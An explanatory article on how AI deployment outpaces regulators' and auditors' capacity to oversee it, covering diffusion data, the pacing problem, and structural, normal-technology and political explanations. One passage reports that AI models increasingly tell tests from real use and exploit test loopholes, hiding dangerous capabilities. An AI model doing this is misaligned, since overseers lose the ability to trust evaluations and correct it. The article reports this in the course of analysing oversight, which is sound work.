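# AI deployment and the capacity of institutions to audit and oversee it

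## What deployment, oversight capacity and the gap between them mean

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out how AI systems behave in use, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. Government regulators, outside auditors and the organisations that use the systems each do part of this work. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, came into wide use within a few years, while governments and firms are still building much of what they need to check it. Researchers and officials disagree about how far oversight lags behind use and whether it can catch up.

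Deployment means putting an AI system into use, as distinct from developing or testing it. The organisation that builds a model or system is the developer, and the one that uses it is the deployer. When a hospital buys software that reads scans, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A company that uses its own model is both. Many recent systems are built on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which people can use for many different tasks. The same model may draft a newsletter in one office and rank job applicants in another. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, meaning those that can seriously affect people. The US government has a similar category, "high-impact" AI, for its own agencies.

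### Diffusion and three different speeds

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population as people and firms adopt it or replace an older technology with it. The number of users plotted against time usually forms an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) gives the electric motor as an example. In 1898 electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in US manufacturing. Their share climbed steadily from 1900 to about 1940 and levelled off at around 90%. The pace differs a great deal between products. Clothes washers took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of US households to three quarters, while video recorders took less than ten.

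The S-shaped adoption curve has two standard explanations. The first is that people differ in how much they would gain from the technology, and each adopts it once the gain exceeds the cost. Most people's gains cluster around the middle, so a falling price brings in a few adopters, then many, then the few who remain. The second is that people hear about the technology from those who already have it, and the news spreads like an infection until hardly anyone is left to tell. Hall adds that adopters rarely go back, because they cannot recover what they spent on learning and reorganising. The steep middle of the curve makes oversight hard to plan, because an inspectorate sized for the flat early years can face several times as many users a few budgets later.

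Counting users also doesn't measure how much they use AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, product development, adoption and diffusion, and argue that each has its own speed limit.

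For oversight, it is enough to distinguish three speeds: how fast models improve, how fast people adopt them, and how fast institutions respond. On the first, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of getting an answer of a given quality from an AI system fell by a factor of more than 280 in the two years to late 2024. Adoption comes later, because an improvement in the laboratory reaches a tax office only when someone there decides to use it. Falling prices shorten that delay, which leaves governments less time to write rules for buying and supervising AI.

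Institutions move more slowly than deployment. The AI Act's duties for one large group of high-risk uses were due on 2 August 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the law of human oversight, records that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027. That is more than three years after the Act came into force. Enforcement also takes time. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law, notes that the EU took almost two years from opening proceedings against the social network X to issuing its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

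### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it is called the pacing problem. The term traces to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, a book of essays that Marchant, Allenby and Herkert edited in 2011. The three were professors at Arizona State University, where they ran a "Pacing Project" on technologies such as nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics. Gary Marchant, a law professor, later defined the problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* as one "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

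In his own chapter of the book, Marchant writes that technology is speeding up, with computing power as the best-known case, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. He also finds laws that assume circumstances won't change. For example, the US Congress tied air-quality requirements to the ozone standard of the day without allowing for changes to it, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically.

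The pacing problem is mainly about rules, so it does not cover everything that can go wrong with oversight. A country can have up-to-date rules on AI and nobody to apply them. How much of the lag in AI oversight the pacing problem explains is disputed.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). On the S-curve, a technology is easy to steer on the flat stretch at the start, but it has few users to learn from. The evidence comes on the steep stretch, when adopters have already invested in the technology and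 firms have an interest in keeping it as it is. For example, regulators started to clean up car exhaust when millions of polluting cars were already on the road.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* examines some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but not disabling. Many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A new industrial process may emit pollutants that are already well understood, for example, so regulators can know what to control before the harm occurs. The article finds regulation more difficult where a risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI models seem to fit both descriptions, which would make AI one of the harder cases.

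Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct later, to keep several technical options open, and to avoid depending on a few very large installations. For example, a hospital can switch off its scan-reading software the day it malfunctions only if it has kept its radiologists in practice. Genus and Stirling complain that the many writers who cite Collingridge's dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

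### Four kinds of oversight

Public regulation is the most visible kind of oversight. A legislature sets duties, and an authority enforces them, for example by fining a company or taking a product off the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and market surveillance authorities in each member state check AI systems once they are on sale or in use.

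An organisation's own controls are the checks it runs on the AI it builds or uses. They include tests before launch, staff who review outputs, and rules on who may overrule a system or switch it off. EU law requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to act. These people are closest to the system, but they work for the organisation that wants to keep it running.

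In an independent audit, an outside party examines an AI system, or how an organisation manages it, against stated criteria. The auditor is more independent than the organisation's own staff but usually sees only what the client agrees to show. An audit also describes the system only as it was when examined, and developers may update the model soon afterwards.

In incident reporting, people or firms report events in which an AI system caused harm, and an authority or a public database collects the reports so that others can investigate and learn from them. Databases differ on whether they include near misses. Reporting can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, if someone notices the fault and connects it to the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the usual weaknesses in healthcare: late reports, incomplete data, and no way to trace a case from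 one organisation's records to another's.

### What oversight capacity consists of

Each kind of oversight needs an institution able to carry it out. Oversight capacity is that ability, and it has six parts: a mandate, staff, money, access, standards and methods. The mandate normally comes from a law.

Suppose a parliament bans hiring software that discriminates and names an authority to enforce the ban, but does nothing else. Without a budget, the authority can't hire anyone. Even with a budget, it has to find engineers who would rather work for it than for an AI company. Those engineers need a right to see the software and its records. They also need a standard, such as how large a difference between the rejection rates of men and women counts as discrimination, and a method, such as which test applications to feed in and how many. If any of these is missing, the authority will complete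 no checks or almost none. The ban might still do some good, because cautious firms would comply anyway, but nobody could tell which firms had complied.

Every part of this story has a counterpart in the literature on AI. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that none of the AI safety institutes in an international network has even a mandate to monitor systems already in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that governments struggle to recruit technical specialists in general, that competition for them is about as fierce in AI as anywhere, and that Brussels and the member states are now bidding against each other. The problem with access is circular. Regulators need information from a company to know which systems it runs internally and what those systems can do, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that only oversight could compel the company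 to provide it.

Standards and methods are easy to overlook because a statute can seem complete without them. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to evaluate them, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the Act deliberately leaves "proper evaluation" undefined, so companies have to define it themselves while specialists still disagree about it. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the Act depends on unfinished technical standards to operate, and that mandates and budgets determine whether any government carries out its commitments on AI.

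Organisations that check their own AI can also lack the capacity to oversee it. Guidance for public bodies often calls for a human to review a system's outputs. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) found no mechanism in that guidance for confirming that qualified reviewers exist or have the power to overrule the system.

Oversight capacity is hard to see from outside, which is one reason people judge oversight by the laws that authorize it. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* warns against this for misinformation law, where formal powers were a poor guide to enforcement. Its dataset does not consistently record staff, funding or caseloads, so it could not measure the shortfall in capacity.

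### Oversight demand and the oversight gap

The remaining terms and their definitions come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues about AI companies that use AI to do their own research and development. Oversight of a process means understanding it and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight capacity is the ability to provide it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight people actually carry out.

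The gap depends on how much oversight actually takes place, not on the capacity for it. Chan and colleagues stress that an organisation may be able to check and still not do it, because checking costs money or because somebody is careless. Even a diligent overseer can miss errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Each scan nominally had a qualified human overseer, but 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance came from automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily.

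The gap can widen or narrow as AI spreads. Demand for oversight rises if AI produces more work for people to review, makes more mistakes than humans did, or is used for more important decisions, and it falls if the systems become more reliable. Capacity may grow because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help monitor one another, but it may shrink if the people who understood the work have left or lost practice.

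Chan and colleagues wrote these definitions for research inside AI companies, but they carry over to AI use in general, and from here on the terms have that wider sense. Inside a single company, the managers who create the demand for oversight can also pay for more of it. In the wider economy, thousands of deployers create the demand, but much of the capacity has to come from regulators and auditors who have no say in how fast AI is deployed.

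Nobody can state the demand for oversight exactly, because people disagree about how much cost and delay safety is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand without specifying its absolute level. Simple arithmetic can do something similar for AI use.

### How the share of checked systems changes

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems that each need one check a year, and its inspectors complete 400 of those checks, or 40%. Each year after that, the number of systems doubles, while the number of checks the inspectors complete grows by 25%.

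| | Systems that need a check | Checks completed | Share checked | Systems left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 600 |
| After one year | 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 1,500 |
| After two years | 4,000 | 625 | about 16% | 3,375 |

In general, if the systems that need a check grow by a factor of (1 + g) a year and completed checks grow by (1 + h), then

share next year = share this year × (1 + h) / (1 + g).

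Here g is 100% and h is 25%, so the share shrinks each year to 1.25/2, or 62.5%, of what it was. It holds steady only when h equals g. The inspectors in the example do nothing wrong, and they complete over 50% more checks than two years earlier. They could truthfully report record activity that year, even though the number of unchecked systems has grown more than fivefold.

The share also does not recover by itself when adoption slows. Suppose the country's adoption levels off at 4,000 systems after two years. If inspection capacity keeps growing by 25% a year, the share gets back above 40% only in the fifth year after that.

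The formula assumes that each system needs its own check. If a hundred employers use the same hiring tool in the same way, one thorough examination might serve most of them. Demand would then grow more slowly than use, and more slowly still if inspectors checked only a sample. The formula can also underestimate demand, since a system that its developer updates every month may need several checks a year. The share counts all systems equally, so 16% could provide better protection than 40% if the inspectors had picked the most dangerous systems first.

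## Three views of why oversight trails AI use

In the worked example above, the share of checked systems fell because use grew faster than inspections. Writers on AI policy disagree about why the same might happen in real institutions. On the structural view, law and government cannot move as fast as AI, whatever anyone decides. On the normal-technology view, AI is spreading at roughly the pace of earlier technologies, and institutions have time to adapt. On the political view, oversight trails because governments and legislatures have declined to authorise or fund it. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and some of the best evidence for each comes from writers who favour another.

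### The structural view: models change in months and laws in years

The argument begins with how fast the models improve. In July 2026 a panel of 40 experts, set up by the UN General Assembly the year before, published its first findings. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk uses start 40 months after the Act entered into force. If the doubling continued throughout that period, systems would be able to complete tasks of this kind that are 50 to 1,000 times as long as those they could complete at the start.

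Lawmaking is slow by comparison, and some laws never come. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, the law professor who co-edited the book on the pacing problem, recalls taking part in discussions fifteen years earlier in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology. Rules that do pass tend to stay as they are. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that US authorities had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. Some of those rules may not have needed updating, so the figures could overstate the neglect.

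Another difficulty is the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with the added problem that testing is becoming less reliable. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. The United Nations panel adds that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see only the results the companies choose to share.

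The last premise concerns AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The panel argues that institutions built to oversee static models, or software whose actions a person approves, are not suited to overseeing agents. If so, even an inspectorate that had caught up with chatbots would have to learn new methods for agents.

People who hold this view conclude that institutions will fall further behind. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in a statement released with the panel's report that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (United Nations, 2026). But the gap would keep widening only if institutions stayed slow. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) contrasts exponential capability with linear oversight, but the straight line in its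 diagram is an assumption, not a measurement.

Critics dispute that assumption. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out how US federal agencies issue rules, and Congress can amend it. Georgetown Law's *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025) proposes replacing the relevant parts with new statutory powers. Agencies could then make rules in shorter, repeated rounds and run "policy sandboxes", experimental regimes of closer supervision whose settings they can adjust as they learn.

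A defender of the structural view can answer that the same slow legislature would have to pass this reform. The better answer is that quicker rulemaking would not produce evidence any sooner, so even an agency that could rewrite its rules every month would still need evidence to decide what to write. The UN panel itself, however, calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and judges that most of the instruments governments need already exist.

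### The normal-technology view: the lag is ordinary or overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the structural view is based on the wrong measure of speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which laboratories improve AI doesn't determine how soon society feels the effects. Overseers have to keep up with deployment, which moves only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their plants around it.

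They argue that deployment is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In a 2023 paper with co-authors, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how far each round of road trials could go beyond the last. The list dates from early in the spread of generative AI, so it is weak evidence about current use.

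Narayanan and Kapoor explain why organisations are wary of complex models using, among other examples, a tool for predicting sepsis that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Yet the title of the study that exposed the failure describes the tool as "widely implemented", so the wariness had not kept it out of hospitals.

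Existing law already applies where AI does reach consequential work. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, supervises medical devices whether or not they contain AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends applying statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety, which don't depend on the technology, while the government gathers evidence. The centre argues on economic grounds that waiting has "option value", because a government can still regulate later, with better information, but may not be able to undo the costs of a premature rule. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments must regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. They cite the curbs on trading that followed the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading may have played a part.

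They do worry that early rules can lock the wrong categories into law. A statute may label all of insurance or hiring high-risk, although the work in those fields ranges from decisions about people to reading text off scanned forms. If a law's requirements depend only on whether a decision is fully automated, firms have no reason to try new kinds of partial supervision, since these bring the same paperwork as no supervision. They don't oppose regulation in general, however. They call the choice between regulation and diffusion a "false tradeoff" and credit US aviation rules from 2016 with speeding the adoption of small drones. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, their objection applies only to aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

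The problem with the argument from slow adoption is that people don't need an organisation's permission to use a chatbot. According to the United Nations panel, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, and at least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. Because of safety rules, a hospital may spend years validating a diagnostic tool, but those rules don't stop its patients from describing the same symptoms to a general-purpose model at home.

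Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they never intended "normal" to mean easy or predictable. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and say they should have made clearer that this applies to diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on people preparing for harm, and no longer on slow adoption to limit it.

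Misuse raises a similar problem. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow economic effects but rejected their account of its dangers. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they concede that an attacker can cause harm without any slow process of organisational adoption. The risk then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They note that software for finding security flaws automatically has been free for years and has mostly helped defenders. Consistent with this, the UN panel reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced AI models. Schools, hospitals and small agencies have no such engineering staff, and Kapoor and Narayanan name them among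 the systems at real risk.

Their remedy needs a government that can pass laws, fund defences and coordinate agencies. They admit that decades of veto points and growing procedure have "hobbled" the US state in these tasks. In slides on the original essay, Narayanan says of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." The reply to Thompson is more pessimistic, and its diagnosis of Washington is close to the political view.

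### Soft law as a second-best answer

Soft law consists of standards, codes of conduct, guidelines and similar measures that nobody can enforce directly in court. Its defenders see structural reasons why oversight lags but aren't alarmed by it. Thierer fully accepts the pacing problem, describes Congress as increasingly a "nonactor" on technology and expects no improvement. He writes that by the time legislators begin to understand one problem, a more pressing one has displaced it. He thinks giving regulators more power wouldn't help, because agencies that try to oversee everything spread their staff and money too thin.

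Thierer proposes to govern most new technology with tools that officials and companies can revise quickly, such as technical standards, private certification, agency guidance and negotiations among companies, officials and civil society groups. Hard law remains as a backstop. People injured by a product can still sue over a defective design, and regulators can still order recalls or pursue deceptive claims. But he thinks formal restrictions may be justified from the start for harms that are highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life.

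Marchant takes a similar position and explains how a code without legal force can still bind people. Scientists need to publish, and leading journals refuse papers on stem cells unless the researchers show that they followed agreed standards. Insurers can decline to cover a company that ignores a guideline. Courts can hold a company liable for damage caused by ignoring a principle the rest of its industry follows.

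The best evidence against soft law comes from Marchant's own research. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met. In the Carnegie Council essay, Marchant proposes copying the programmes that work, which have credible indirect enforcement and are regarded as legitimate. He grants that AI is a hard case. Companies readily follow standards that make their products work together, but he expects more resistance to guidelines that reduce their profits, such as one against manipulating users.

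Soft law also fills only part of the gap in capacity. It can supply standards and methods sooner than a legislature could, but it doesn't give an authority the right to see a company's records or the money to hire people who can interpret them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and that most such risk management remains voluntary.

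### The political view: the lag is a choice

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the idea of "technical debt", a phrase the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, to American technology policy. Software developers take on technical debt when they ship code with shortcuts that someone will have to fix later. Each new feature then takes more work to add than the last, until the team has to stop and rebuild. A government takes on regulatory debt when it doesn't pass laws suited to new technologies and the companies that sell them, and relies instead on laws meant for other purposes and industries.

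They argue that the debt is older than generative AI. Developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run them on cloud computers and offer them through search engines, browsers and app stores. The United States never dealt with the problems of those markets, including surveillance and the dominance of a few firms. They say a law covering only a handful of advanced AI companies may be necessary but would leave those problems in place.

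Their main example of a patch dates from June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed its rival OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. The episode fits the structural view poorly, because the government could act fast enough when it wanted to, though it had no law designed for the purpose.

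Ramzanali and Lenhart also doubt that an industry body could provide the missing oversight. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a regulator for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers police themselves. They reply that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law under the supervision of a government agency. They want Congress to create an expert agency and give it rules to enforce on safety testing, competition and data protection.

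Other evidence supports the claim that people chose the lag. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give members nonpartisan technical advice, but stopped funding it in 1995, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. Thierer notes that a congressional audit agency has rebuilt some of that capacity since 2019. California and New York now require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The AI Now Institute describes repeated federal attempts during 2025 to block state AI laws, and slowness can't explain attempts to stop others from regulating.

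The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, has about $15 million, less than it needs for the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it, according to estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute estimated that a minimal version of those tasks would cost $26 million a year and the full list at least $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. To match the share of its budget that the UK government spends on its own testing institute, the US government would have to spend $850 million. The administration could give CAISI more money without waiting for Congress, because CAISI's parent agency has an account of about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible.

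The $84 million figure comes from an organisation that wants CAISI to grow, and it is based on interviews with testing organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. The British comparison does not depend on such an estimate. Both governments face the same models, so the pace of AI can't explain why one devotes so much more of its budget to testing them. However, CAISI examines models, so even with full funding it would not check how a hospital or an employer uses them.

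The most serious objection to the political view is that money can't buy a method nobody has invented. The Institute for Progress itself describes testing for hidden backdoors and for resistance to deliberate attack as an open research problem, but it argues that CAISI could put many more people on such problems before the returns diminished. A subtler objection is that if successive Congresses make the same choice, calling it a choice explains little, and the veto points that Kapoor and Narayanan describe begin to look structural. But state legislatures and the British government faced the same technology and chose differently.

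Political will is also hard to measure. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* compares regulatory activity with news coverage and internet searches, but its tests were inconclusive on whether public attention leads to regulation or whether attention, laws and new capabilities just rise together.

### The factual questions that divide them

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much delay to accept for more safety, but it also involves four factual questions. The table gives the answer to each question that best fits each view. Some of these answers follow from a view's premises, though its holders don't state them.

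| Question | Structural view | Normal-technology view | Political view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How deep does AI use go? | Deep, with high-stakes uses arriving before the rules | Wide but shallow, and shallowest where errors cost most | It varies, and harm collects where earlier laws left gaps |
| How fast does each kind of capacity grow? | More slowly than use, for every kind and in every country | Fast enough, mostly within existing regulators and the organisations that use AI | Unevenly, in line with budgets and mandates |
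| Did earlier gaps close unaided? | Some closed, but slower technologies gave institutions more time | Largely, through experience, liability and gradual changes to the rules | No, they closed after legislatures created agencies and funded them |
| Must checking grow in step with use? | Yes, and faster still for AI agents | No, because a few uses carry most of the risk and users do much of the checking | Only partly, because a well-funded centre can test a model once for everyone |

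Bengio and colleagues write that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this comparison leaves out how many hours people use AI and how much more a computer cost than a chatbot. Hours of use in high-stakes work would be a better measure of the depth of use, provided the count includes use that no employer or hospital has approved.

Figures from a single country are weak evidence about why capacity grows slowly, since a weak regulator is compatible with both the structural and the political view. Comparisons between countries, or between agencies in one country, are more informative. If capacity lags by a similar margin everywhere, the cause is probably structural. If capacity rises sharply wherever a legislature provides money and powers, the political view becomes more plausible. The normal-technology view would become less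 plausible if even well-established regulators, such as those for medicines and aviation, could not extend their work to AI.

Historical cases are harder to use as evidence, because a gap closing "unaided" can mean several things. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that companies and engineers defended the early internet against worms and other attacks without restricting access to computers. They also concede that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage. A gap can therefore close without a new agency but still allow considerable damage in the meantime.

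Whether checking must grow in step with AI use depends partly on who does it and how long tests last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's work, in which case some oversight would grow automatically with use. The Institute for Progress assumes that many of CAISI's tests, once built, can run for years before they need major updates. If so, a central laboratory can serve many more users at little extra cost. But the United Nations panel reports that models already score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, and that keeping measurement accurate takes constant work on harder ones. If tests become too easy within months, the cost of testing will rise even in a year when nobody new adopts AI.

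## How fast and how deeply AI use is spreading

Surveys of AI use can measure three things. Breadth is the share of people or organisations that use AI at all. Intensity is how often they use it and for how long. Consequence is whether the output decides anything important, such as who gets a loan or which drug a patient takes. Researchers have good data on breadth, some on intensity and very little on consequence, although consequence matters most in deciding how much checking AI needs.

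### A survey designed for comparison with the PC

In 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions about generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) describes the survey's design. About 5,000 people answer each wave, out of a commercial panel of some 15 million. Panel members sign up online, so they aren't a random sample of the country. To correct for this, the economists set targets for age, education, income and other traits, and weight the answers to match the government's main labour survey. They also checked their results against a Pew Research Center survey, which sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and the economists' figure, from later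 that year, was 29%.

Respondents read a short definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Those with jobs then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and everyone answers a similar question about use outside work. The economists copied the wording from questions about computers that the US government first asked in 1984.

Small changes to a questionnaire can change the results. The survey by Bick and colleagues used to begin by asking whether people had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the rest. In August 2025 they asked a randomly chosen group about use first. In that group, 88% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 80% of those asked in the old order. Some people may have said no because they guessed it would shorten the survey. Correcting for this raised the 2024 figures by five or six percentage points.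 As a result, the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts use in late 2024 at 45% of adults, up from about 40% in the first version.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of adults used generative AI for some purpose in May 2026, the newest survey wave, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. Use has not started to level off. The latest quarterly rise in the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* was almost four percentage points, as large as any since the series began in August 2024.

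### The PC and the internet

To compare technologies, the economists count the years since each one's first mass-market product. They date the PC from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet from April 1995, when the US government opened it to commercial traffic, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years after each technology's starting date, 20% of adults used a computer and 56% used generative AI. The internet took seven years to reach 60%, and generative AI passed that level in three and a half.

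The result depends on the starting dates, which the economists chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977, and dating the PC from that year would make its spread look even slower. An earlier date for generative AI would shrink its lead, but the date would have to be about 2019 for its pace to match the internet's.

Generative AI's lead over the PC is smaller at work. In 1984, 25% of workers used a computer for their jobs. The first version of the paper estimated that 27% used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that the two technologies had spread at about the same pace. In the corrected figures, generative AI is ahead at work too. The difference was much larger outside work, where the early figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for the PC.

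Narayanan and Kapoor point out that PCs also cost far more than chatbots. The low price of chatbots makes them harder to oversee. An employer in 1984 usually had to buy the computer, so somebody in the firm had approved it and knew where it was. When an employee uses a free chatbot, the firm has no purchase to trace.

### Why the estimates run from 18% to 78%

Other surveys give very different figures. The adoption monitor in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* uses the 62% figure for individuals. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks employees recruited by random sampling. The Census Bureau surveys businesses, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior leaders in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. Allen (2026) compares the two surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

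| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for any purpose | 62% (May 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45% (May 2026) |
| Gallup | Employees | Any AI at work, at least a few times a year | 53% (August 2026) |
| Census Bureau | Businesses | AI in any business function | About 18% (December 2025), about 25% (late 2026) |
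| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders | AI anywhere in the firm, weighted by number of employees | 78% (November 2025) |

Much of the difference between the two business surveys comes from how they count firms. Suppose a town has 99 firms with ten employees each, none of which uses AI, and one firm with 1,000 employees that does. Only 1% of firms use AI, but about half of workers have an employer that uses it. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms, though less than in this example. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ 27% of workers. Fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees, and they employ 56% of workers.

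Allen thinks these differences in sampling and counting are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. They can't be the only reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the figure from senior leaders. Allen suggests the rest of the gap could arise because executives feel pressure to report that their firms use AI and people answering the Census survey leave out minor uses.

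Survey wording also affects the measured share of firms using AI. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which would exclude an accounts department that uses a chatbot. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a European survey covering both kinds of use, five times as many firms used AI for any business purpose as for production. The American share was still below 10% in September 2025, under the old question, and reached 18% by December. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording.

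Figures since then are comparable with one another. From December 2025 to early May 2026, the share stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By late 2026 it had reached a quarter, Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

The surveys of workers also differ on the trend. Stanford's monitor includes one recent survey in which use at work fell, but Gallup and Bick's group both found that it kept rising.

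In early 2026 *Mind the Gap* found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across six European countries, where Italy was lowest at 26%. Differences in the mix of workers, occupations, industries and firm sizes account for more than half of the gap, and most of the rest is associated with how strongly employers encourage staff to use AI. European regulators therefore have somewhat less AI use per worker to oversee, but the share of European firms using AI has more than doubled since 2023.

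### How breadth, intensity and consequence affect oversight demand

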